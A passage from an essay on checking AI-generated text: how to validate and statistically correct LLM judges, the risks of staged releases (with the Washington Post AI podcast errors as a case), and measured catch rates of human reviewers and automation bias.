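- **Development set (40–45%).** The team compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, rewrites the instructions and tries again.
- **Test set (40–45%).** The judge grades these once, when the team has finished making changes.

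The development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. *Validate Evaluator*, a version of this procedure for coding agents on skills.sh, has the team rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge is right about more than 90% of the passes and more than 90% of the fails in the development set. After many rewrites, the instructions may suit those articles but work badly on others, so the team needs a test set that it didn't use while rewriting.

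Failing examples may be hard to find, because the two sets need 60 to 100 of them for one failure mode and the 2,000 help articles contain only 60 serious errors of all kinds. The team could make more by deleting the warning from good articles, but a judge that flags those articles may still miss ones in which the model never wrote the warning.

Ten judges would need 1,000 to 2,000 labels, although a person can label an article for several failure modes in one reading. *AI Evals* advises building judges only for problems that persist after the team has fixed its prompt, partly because judges need weekly maintenance. For a single batch of 2,000 articles, people might as well read many of them directly. The same labels are much more useful for a chatbot that answers thousands of new questions every week.

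### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Describing a judge's performance takes two numbers, its catch rate and its false-alarm rate (the share of good articles it flags by mistake). Accuracy alone can mislead, as raw agreement between annotators can, because a judge that passed all 2,000 articles would be 97% accurate without catching any bad ones.

Real judges have come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged whether feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Even leading models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With those rates, a judge of the help articles would agree with the expert about 94% of the time and miss three-quarters of the bad articles. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the same study, a model's rating in head-to-head contests did not predict how well it spotted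 invalid feedback. Those models are more than a year old, but a team can use its own labels to repeat the test on a new model.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the team's judges together catch 80% of the 60 bad articles and wrongly flag 5% of the 1,940 good ones. They flag 48 bad articles and 97 good ones, so about two out of three flags are wrong.

### Correcting the judge's error rate

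These judges flag 145 articles, or 7.25% of the batch, which is more than twice the true error rate. If the team knows the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f*, it can work backwards from the flagged share *s* to the true error rate *e*:

*s* = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*), so *e* = (*s* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

Here the correction gives (7.25% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 3%, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

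The team has to estimate *c* and *f* from its labelled articles. If the test set contains 50 good articles and the judge's real false-alarm rate is 5%, the judge will usually flag two or three of them. Two false alarms would give a corrected error rate of 4.3%, three would give 1.7%, and four would give a rate below zero.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. Written for error rates, with *N* judged articles and labels for *b* bad and *g* good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is

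[*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* + *e*² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*b* + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*g*]/(*c* − *f*)²

With 50 labels each for good and bad articles, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Reading 100 random articles and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 3 points. When the judge is used, 96% of the variance comes from the false-alarm term, which is estimated from good articles, so most of the labels should go to good articles when errors are rare. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about 10 labels of each kind and using the results to divide up the rest.

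The correction also becomes unstable when *c* is close to *f*, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge on one model's outputs and using the results to correct its scores for another's. On a set of biology questions, one judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate differed by 0.09 on one model's answers and by 0.38 on another's. In one case, using a shared correction for two models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. If the team switches to a new model for its help articles, it should label some of the new articles before trusting the judge's old rates.

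### Kim's two-stage design

Researchers often compare an LLM judge with experts on a convenient set of examples, report good agreement, then discard the experts' ratings and rely on the judge alone. Jane Paik Kim, a researcher at Stanford, objects to this practice. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), Kim proposes that the judge rate every output, people rate a random subset, and the final estimate use both sets of ratings.

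In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's average rating over all outputs plus the average human rating minus the average judge rating in the subset. Suppose reviewers read 200 random articles and find that 6 (3%) are bad, while the judge flagged 15 of the same 200 (7.5%). The judge's rate was 4.5 percentage points too high in the subset. Subtracting 4.5 points from the judge's rate for the whole batch, 7.25%, gives an estimate of 2.75%.

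For this judge, the simple version is less precise than the 200 human ratings alone, because it counts every flag as a whole error when only a third of flags are correct. The team can instead use the judge's verdict to predict what a person would say. A flagged article would count as about a third of an error, and a passed one as less than a hundredth. The team then uses the human ratings to correct these predictions.

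Statisticians call this estimator "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the assumed chances of selecting each output are right. The team knows those chances because it chooses the subset itself, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

How many human ratings the team needs depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Let *T* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, *N* the number of outputs the judge rates, π the share of those that people also rate, and σ² the variance of the human ratings. Kim's formula is

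σ²/*T* = (1/*N*) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − R²)]

The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all *N* outputs. The second is the uncertainty added by relying on the judge for most of them, and it shrinks as the judge improves or people rate more outputs.

Take a team that wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has 2,000 judged outputs and an R² of 0.7. The σ² cancels, leaving

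2,000/200 = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × 0.3

so (1 − π)/π is 30 and π is 1/31. People have to rate 2,000/31, or about 65 outputs. Judging more outputs helps very little after that, because the number of human ratings never falls below *T* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. This table gives the number of human ratings needed to match the precision of 200.

| R² | 400 judged outputs | 2,000 judged outputs | Minimum, however many outputs the judge rates |
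|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. The judge that catches 80% of bad articles and wrongly flags 5% of good ones has an R² of only about 0.24, because most of its flags are wrong. Even with 2,000 judged articles, the team would still need about 156 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings without the judge. To reach 0.7 at a 3% error rate, a judge that catches 85% of bad articles could wrongly flag only about one good article in 200.

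The team also has to estimate R² from a small pilot. If it plans for an R² of 0.7 and collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 0.4, it gets the precision of about 106 human ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

### More human ratings where the judge is weaker

A judge may predict human ratings well for one group of outputs and badly for another. In Kim's example, there are two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Rating 150 from the first and 45 from the second would also be precise enough, but it takes 195 ratings because most of them are in the group where the judge already predicts well.

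The saving over treating both groups equally is small, though. By the same formula, rating the same share of each group would take about 101 ratings, only 7 more. In Kim's comparisons, the saving reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but was just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

### Other rules for the number of labels

Arawjo, whose software evalstats applies a similar correction, recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each prompt or model under comparison. Its formula for the effective number of human ratings is Kim's formula rearranged:

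*T* = *n*/(1 − R² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

where *n* is the number of human ratings collected. With 30 human ratings, 300 judged outputs and an R² of 0.4, the team gets the precision of about 47 human ratings. Arawjo suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2, where it adds almost nothing. For the help articles, where errors are rare, 30 would again be too few.

Arawjo also requires the team to use separate examples for developing the judge and for the correction. Even glancing at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt makes the judge look better on those examples than it is.

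In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the correction was needed even though the judges agreed well with people. Six models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed well with human raters on a random sample (a kappa of 0.66). The uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference between topics, but the corrected analysis found no significant difference, and neither did human scores for all 860 essays. The judges had scored essays on one topic slightly too high. A team comparing two prompts could make the same mistake if its judge gives higher scores to the style of one prompt's output.

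*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a judge could replace one human annotator. It starts with three human annotations of each item, replaces one with the judge's verdict and measures how well the three now agree. It repeats this on many random resamples to check whether disagreement rises by more than a small margin, which is 10% by default.

About 100 items are often enough for this test. For judges that passed with 300 items, the typical minimum was 111. But each item needs at least three human annotations, so a team with only one expert would need two more people and over 300 labels in total.

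Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one dataset and none passing on four. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. A pass means only that the judge is about as good as a typical annotator, so a judge that overlooks missing warnings could pass if all the annotators overlook them too.

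### Where judges and experts disagree

Averages across tasks can hide large differences. Kim cites a study of empathy in conversations, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which agreement between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. The judge matched or beat the typical agreement between experts on 15 of the 21. It tended to do worst where the experts also disagreed, which suggests that some of those dimensions were poorly defined. For a help article, both people and LLM judges may have more trouble answering "is this explanation friendly enough?" than "does this step exist?"

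Better models reduce some problems without removing them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges chose the better of two answers. A strong judge still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers appeared in the opposite order. A majority vote among copies of the same model helped little because the copies made largely the same mistakes.

### One hundred planted errors

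Combining different models can help more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

The 7 errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, in one paper Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan for a study in advance) and about whether the authors had reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer should ask about both.

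Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and the 11 systems together made 3,641. Some of these will have been duplicates, and others may have described real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. A team that wanted to catch all 93 errors would have to sort through all 3,641 comments. The benchmark also used another model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked those decisions. It tested models from March to June 2026, so current ones may do better.

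The systems reviewed whole papers without being told what was missing, which is harder than the job Husain and Shankar give a judge. Once a team knows that articles about restoring files must mention overwriting, a judge can check that they do. But it may well miss an omission that nobody has thought to look for.

### Criteria drift

The human labels can change as well. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that developers revised their standards while grading outputs, and called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also learn what their criteria should be by grading. More recent work, such as *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), still starts from this finding.

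Suppose an expert passes 40 articles about moving and restoring files, then notices in the 41st that restoring a file can overwrite a newer copy. From then on, the expert fails every article that doesn't mention this risk. If nobody revises the earlier labels, the judge will learn from two conflicting standards, and its measured catch rate will partly reflect the expert's change of mind.

The team can let the expert read freely before labelling anything for the judge, which error analysis already requires. It can also regrade earlier articles whenever the standard changes. Shankar and colleagues warn that a new prompt or model may bring new criteria too. Some labels would then need checking again even though the articles hadn't changed.

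Kim's method has the same weakness because it treats human ratings as correct. It estimates what the reviewers would have said if they had read everything, so it leaves out any errors they would have missed.

### An accurate estimate doesn't repair the articles

Defenders of the view can reply that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people rate a random subset to the right standard. The estimate also includes kinds of error that no judge was built to find, because the reviewers can fail an article for any reason.

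However, reading a random subset still corrects very little. The 156 articles people need to read when using the judge described above would include only about five of the 60 bad ones.

To correct more errors, the team would have to read the 145 articles the judge flagged. These contain 48 of the 60 serious errors, while 145 random articles would contain about four. The judge is therefore far more useful for finding bad articles than one would expect from its R² of 0.24. To read both the flagged articles and a random 145, the team would have to open about 290 articles, since a few would be in both groups.

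Even if the reviewers found every error in those 290 articles, about 11 bad articles would remain among the rest. If the judge missed them because they leave out a warning nobody had thought of, improving its instructions for the known failure modes wouldn't help it catch them.

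## The view that a team can release with a warning and learn from use

The producing team could publish now, warn customers that the articles may contain mistakes, and correct any that customers report, instead of spending weeks looking for the last 11 bad articles. On this view, the team doesn't have to check everything first, because real use will reveal problems that no reviewer thought to look for. The team should still start with few users and be able to reverse the release quickly.

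### What real use can reveal

The case for this view is strongest for live and personalised answers, which don't exist until a customer asks for them. Customers also ask in ways that testers who know the product don't, such as writing "my stuff is gone" instead of "How do I restore a deleted file?", or asking about two accounts in one message.

Real use also produces far more answers than a test. Suppose a chatbot makes a particular mistake in one in 10,000 answers. If a team reads 100 trial answers, there is a 1% chance that the mistake appears among them. If the chatbot answers 5,000 customers a day, the chance that the mistake occurs at least once in a week is 97%.

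Delaying release can also hurt customers. Without a chatbot, they may wait a day for a support agent, who also makes mistakes, or they may guess. A fair comparison is between the chatbot and these alternatives, and an imperfect chatbot could easily be better.

### Releasing in stages

A careful release starts inside the company. Employees use the chatbot for their own work and can recognise wrong answers because they know the product. But there are few of them, and they rarely ask the questions a confused newcomer would.

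The team then switches the chatbot on for a small share of customers, such as 1%. The team should pick these customers at random, because volunteers may be more forgiving and more skilled than others. It monitors the group's complaints, corrections and requests for a human agent, and compares the figures with those for everyone else.

Before starting, the team decides which results would make it stop. If none of them occur, it extends the new version to perhaps 10% of customers, and later to everyone. Otherwise it rolls back, returning customers to the previous version.

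Here is the exposure at each stage for a product with 500,000 daily users, one output per user and an error rate of 2%. The last column assumes that users report one faulty output in 50, an invented figure.

| Share of users | Outputs a day | Faulty outputs a day | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

Starting with 1% of users therefore prevents 9,900 faulty outputs a day. But with only two reports a day, the team would struggle to notice a change quickly. If a new prompt doubled the error rate to 4%, the team would expect four reports a day, but even at the old error rate it would get four or more about one day in seven. After a week it would expect 28 reports instead of 14, which is much harder to explain by chance. By then, 1,400 faulty outputs would have reached users.

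A rollback also affects only future outputs. It can't restore a file that a customer has already overwritten, so even 1% may be too many for answers about deleting data.

### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post added an AI-generated news briefing called Your Personal Podcast to its mobile app. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* describes episodes of about four stories, which the software chooses based on the listener's history and interests. Two artificial hosts discuss each story for less than two minutes. Listeners can choose the topics, the hosts and the length, and the episode changes during the day.

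The Post was already using an LLM judge to check its scripts. Its head of product, Bailey Kattleman, told NPR, the American public radio network, that one language model turns a Post story into a short script and a second model checks the script for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized*).

The news site Semafor obtained the results of the Post's internal tests, which Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers read some of the scripts and marked each as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% failed. The reviewers expected little improvement from further small changes to the prompt and thought such changes could add risk. The product review team recommended release anyway. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors.

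The failure rates are a poor estimate of how many scripts contained a serious error, and they may be too high. The Post wanted as complete a list of problems as possible, so it sensibly told its testers to fail any script they had doubts about. But even if only one failed script in ten contained a serious error, that would be about 7% or 8% of all scripts. At 7%, about a quarter of four-story episodes would contain at least one serious error, assuming one script per story and errors independent of each other.

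Less than 48 hours after the Washington Post launched its AI-generated podcasts, people at the paper had found mistakes. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported that the mistakes ranged from mispronounced words to misattributed and invented quotes. Sometimes the hosts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

### The newsroom's objection and the company's defence

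Some newsroom staff said such errors could get a human journalist fired. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called them "frustrating for all of us". One editor wanted the Post to withdraw the tool immediately, and pointed out that the White House had just launched a website attacking journalists, partly over stories with corrections. The newsroom's union told Chappell that the Post issues a correction when a story contains an error, and asked why it should support technology held to a lower standard.

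The Post replied that digital products develop this way. A spokesperson told Tani that a product goes through research, design and a beta, a version people can use while the company is still testing it, and that the company launches it only if it succeeds with customers. After the test results leaked, the Post repeated this defence to the entertainment news site TheWrap and said it would keep publishing the podcasts, according to the site's article *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

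Before the launch, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, told the podcast host Morrissey in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy* that for technology people "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", while media people often act as if it is. He said he could see both sides, since a newspaper can't take back what it has printed. He also argued that one article can't suit every reader, and that publishers who don't offer other formats will lose their audience to companies that do. Arc XP (2026), the Post's software business, responded to the worry about standards by saying that the newsroom's reporting remains the source of truth.

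Khosla's point is reasonable for a mispronounced name but much weaker for an invented quote. Accurate reporting doesn't help a listener who hears only an inaccurate summary of it.

The Post was still working on AI podcasts in 2026. In May, the description of an interview with Khosla in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) referred to the Post as "experimenting with personalized AI podcasts". In February, the Post had begun cutting a third of its workforce and told staff it would suspend another podcast, Post Reports, according to Fox 5 DC's *Washington Post layoffs*. Kattleman had said the AI product wasn't meant to replace traditional podcasts, and the cuts, which reached every department, don't show that it did.

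### How well the Post followed the method

The best argument for learning from use is that a team can't foresee every failure. Before release, though, the Post's testers had failed most of the scripts, and its reviewers doubted that small prompt changes would fix them. More listeners could reveal further problems, but the Post already knew that the scripts fell short of its standards.

The release wasn't small either. Digiday reported that registered users of the app could listen from the first day and that the Post would promote the podcast through app notifications. A beta label marks a product as unfinished, but it doesn't limit how many users receive a faulty output.

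The Post also planned to judge success by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged. These are sensible measures of whether people like a podcast, but they also improve when a listener enjoys an episode with an invented quote and comes back the next day. The company's internal quality score included factual accuracy and attribution, but it also covered the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was, so it could rise while the number of false quotes stayed the same.

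An editor may have been able to check every script before release. Deck, a journalist at Harvard's Nieman Lab, told Chappell that this level of personalisation was arguably beyond what any podcast team could produce by hand. That is right about whole episodes, since 100 stories make about 3.9 million possible sets of four. But if the software reuses one script per story, an editor has only 100 scripts to check. If three pairs of hosts each need their own version, there are 300, and at two minutes each an editor could listen to all of them in ten hours. A newsroom might consider that too expensive, or too slow for breaking news. The Post also planned to add live answers to listeners' questions, which no editor could hear first.

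### Apple's summaries and Amazon's recaps

Other companies have withdrawn features after public errors. In December 2024 the BBC complained about an iPhone notification that Apple's software had written from BBC headlines. It contained the false claim that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. Developers and volunteers had tried early versions of the summaries for months before the general release, and Apple still called the feature a beta. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Later that year it brought them back as an option, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

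Apple learned about a problem and acted on it, which supporters of early release could call a success. But the BBC, whose name appeared on the false notification, had to complain first, and it had never agreed to take part in the test.

Amazon withdrew its AI-generated video recaps of television series in December 2025, about a month after introducing them as a beta for a few of its own shows. Its recap of *Fallout* had dated a flashback to the 1950s, although the scene takes place in 2077. A recap is fixed and only a few minutes long, so someone who knew the series could have watched the recap before release. Amazon didn't need its customers to find the mistake.

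The same is true of the short news summaries that The Daily Beast tried having AI write. They were only about 150 words long and took less than a minute to read, but an error still got past the site's safeguards, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### What users notice and report

Staff raised the alarm about the Post's podcasts. They knew the stories, so they could tell when a quote was wrong. A listener who has never read the article has nothing to compare the quote with.

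Users of a help article are better able to notice errors, because they try the instructions, but some errors are harder to notice than others. A customer will see at once that the Tools menu is missing. A customer who isn't told that restoring a file overwrites the current copy will find out only after losing that copy, and may not realize even then that the restore caused the loss.

User reports are therefore most dependable for mistakes that stop someone straight away, which are often the least harmful. The mistake in one answer out of 10,000 had a 97% chance of occurring within a week, but if customers report one faulty output in 50, the chance that anyone reports it that week is only about 7%.

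The team can do better by reading some of the real answers. During the first stage, a random 100 of the 5,000 daily answers would contain about two errors, as many as customers report in a day. A reviewer would miss some errors but might catch others that customers can't recognise. The answers also respond to real questions, so the team doesn't have to guess what customers will ask. This seems to be the most useful part of a limited release, and it requires people to keep reading after the launch.

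### What a warning can do

A warning can at least stop a company from implying that someone has checked the text. In its app, the Post tells listeners to "verify information" by comparing the podcast with its source material. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes a similar notice from Google that its AI-generated Audio Overviews "may contain inaccuracies or audio glitches".

A listener can't tell from either notice which sentence to doubt. Following the Post's advice means reading all four articles, which leaves little need for the podcast, and someone who is driving can't do it. A more specific warning, such as "The hosts' quotes may not be exact", would help more, but a newspaper considering that warning would probably remove the quotes instead.

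People also repeat what they hear, usually without the warning. A misquoted person is harmed even if every listener saw the notice, because other people may now believe the quote. Professional journalists can pass on such mistakes too. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that The New York Times published a quote from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he hadn't used. Even if the tool had shown the journalist a warning, the newspaper's readers wouldn't have seen it.

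The team can correct the article or remove the episode. If the team recorded who received the content, it can also contact those people, but not everyone they told.

### When reviewers find the errors and the company releases anyway

The Post reviewed its scripts, so public AI mistakes don't always come from a failure to review. Reading more scripts before the launch would mostly have turned up more failures.

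A careful review can also miss errors. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later discovered that 26 of its quotes didn't hold up, and that AI had invented some of them. Someone who looked up each quote in its source would have had a good chance of finding these errors, while another round of the same editing might not have helped.

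The Post had not set a test result that would stop the release. Even a very lenient rule, such as not launching while more than half the scripts fail, would have blocked it after any of the three rounds. To make such a rule binding, the company would have to agree on it before seeing the results and let someone outside the product team enforce it.

Managers can have good reasons to overrule a reviewer. A tester who fails a script over an awkward pause gives them useful information, but not a strong reason to cancel a launch. With only a pass or fail for each script, managers can't tell how many failures were over problems like this. A separate count of invented and misattributed quotes would have been more useful, because testers could check each quote against the original article and would rarely have had to fail one "as a precaution".

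## How many errors human reviewers catch

Every approach so far, including the one that gives most of the reading to an LLM judge, depends on how many errors people notice when they read. The examples have mostly assumed a catch rate of 60%. In recent experiments with AI-written messages and code, people caught only about a third to two-fifths of the serious errors researchers showed them. Reviewers do sometimes catch 80% or more, mainly when finding errors is their whole task.

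### Measuring a catch rate

The simplest way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant some. For example, someone changes "30 days" to "60 days" in one help article, deletes the warning about overwriting from another, and keeps a private list of the changes to compare with the reviewer's corrections. Before publishing, the team uses the list to remove every planted error the reviewer missed.

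Planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee radiologist inserted errors into 100 reports, trying to imitate realistic cases, and certified radiologists then decided together which ones to keep. They kept 397 errors, between two and seven per report, and included 20 reports without any. Reports without errors show how often a reviewer objects to something that was right.

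A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Measuring a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted errors.

Alternatively, a second team can audit work that the first has approved. An audit finds real errors, so nobody has to invent any. But the auditors miss some too, which makes the first team's catch rate look higher than it is. The same happens when users don't report every error.

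Some audits can't be used to calculate a catch rate. The Decoder reported that a company that detects AI-written text had counted more than 100 fake citations that got past the peer reviewers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That count leaves out any fake citations the reviewers did notice, so their catch rate could have been high or low.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a test of this kind in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name and one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. Another did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last misidentified a child's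 diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving a child's diabetic emergency. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

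Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing anything, and at least four others edited the text but left the error in. Edits were therefore not reliable evidence that a physician had checked the draft.

At the physicians' catch rate, someone who read all 2,000 help articles would miss about 40 of the 60 serious errors. The physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of their drafts were faulty, compared with 3% of the help articles, and errors are probably easier to catch when they are common. The study also had no group checking the same errors in colleagues' drafts, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from AI.

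*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with human ones. Ten trainee physicians edited two accounts of each of 100 admissions to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, one written by the patient's own physicians and one by a model. The trainees had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each account, and nobody told them which was which. They changed 31.5% of the text of the AI drafts and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

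Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals. They gave 200 ratings of which version was freer of invented or mistaken statements. Of these, 129 were ties, 52 favoured the physician-drafted version and 19 favoured the AI-drafted one. Most of the 52 preferences were slight, and the AI-drafted versions scored better for completeness. The physicians compared finished texts and didn't count the errors in the drafts, so their ratings don't give a catch rate. Still, Small and colleagues call the ratings the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors.

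The trainees didn't know which drafts came from a model, although they may sometimes have guessed, so deference to a machine probably isn't the main explanation. The AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. They may also have looked so finished that the trainees saw less reason to check them. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need that workaround.

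Clinicians can also discard a draft. An automated checker in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 replies that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians may have been good at recognising bad drafts, or easy questions may have produced drafts that were both more accurate and more convenient to use. A few types of error were more common in the drafts they used, including failing to say that a patient needed more urgent care. The difference for that error was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts, which is too few to support a conclusion.

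### Programmers checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had warned the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

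The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, though each of these groups had only six or seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Most participants who missed a defect didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip further checks.

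Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide, at least when comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded. Across all silent defects, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fix. Successful reviewers also spent more of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about unusual cases.

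### Checking work written by people

People miss many errors in human work too. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method of code inspection. Members of a small team first study the code alone, and then a moderator leads them through it in a meeting of at most two hours. They record the defects for the author to fix later. In one early project, inspections found 82% of all the errors found during development. In examples from several companies that Fagan published ten years later, the share ranged from about half to 93%. These figures leave out errors that nobody found, so the true catch rates were lower.

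Reading speed also matters. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed records from programmers who reviewed their own code during a training course. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects, and faster readers tended to find a smaller share.

Results for spreadsheets are similar. In a study by Raymond Panko (1999), students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%.

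The highest individual detection rates come from radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted common errors, including omissions, misspellings and left-right mix-ups, in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report. Readers can spot some of these errors from the text alone, such as a misspelling or a report that mentions the left knee in one line and the right knee in the next. They could not spot a false "60 days" in a help article this way.

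Here is how many of the 60 serious errors would remain after one full reading at each of these rates.

| Reviewers and material | Catch rate | Errors left, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, AI-drafted replies (PcMED Project) | about 33% | 40 |
| Programmers, an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | 36 |
| Programmers, their own code, read slowly (Kemerer and Paulk) | over 50% | under 30 |
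| Students, a spreadsheet, working alone (Panko) | 63% | 22 |
| Less senior radiology doctors, radiology reports (Gertz and colleagues) | 80% | 12 |
| Senior radiologists, radiology reports (Gertz and colleagues) | 89% | 6 |

The two lowest rates are for AI output, but that doesn't prove that people check a model's work less well than a colleague's. The errors differed in difficulty, and the physicians were answering patients while the radiologists were looking for mistakes. Experiments that change only the suggestion a reviewer sees, or only its stated source, provide better evidence.

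### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

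These doctors could usually classify a mammogram correctly, so lack of knowledge explains little of the drop. The results suggest that an expert reviewer who sees the model's answer first may do worse than the same expert working alone. The numbers can't be applied directly to a real clinic, though, because the AI system was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong.

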